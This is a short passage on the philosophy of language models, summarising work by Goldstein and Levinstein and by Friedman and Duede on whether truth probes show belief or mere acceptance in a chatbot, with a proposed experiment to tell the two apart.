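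Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Friedman and Duede (2026) write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether the representations of truth that researchers have found in language models guide what the models do.

Friedman and Duede are more doubtful about looking inside the model. Researchers often use a probe, a small network trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. The probe may be detecting something that usually goes with truth, such as what experts widely believe. It also can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance, which is treating something as true for the purpose at hand.

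Suppose a chatbot's instructions state that the other player is rich, and a probe finds that the model represents this as true. The chatbot may believe it, or may only accept it for the sake of the game. Friedman and Duede point out that beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, while acceptance depends on the practical stakes. To tell which, an experimenter would have to vary the evidence about the other player's wealth separately from the number of tokens at stake, and see whether the chatbot still acts as if the other player were rich.
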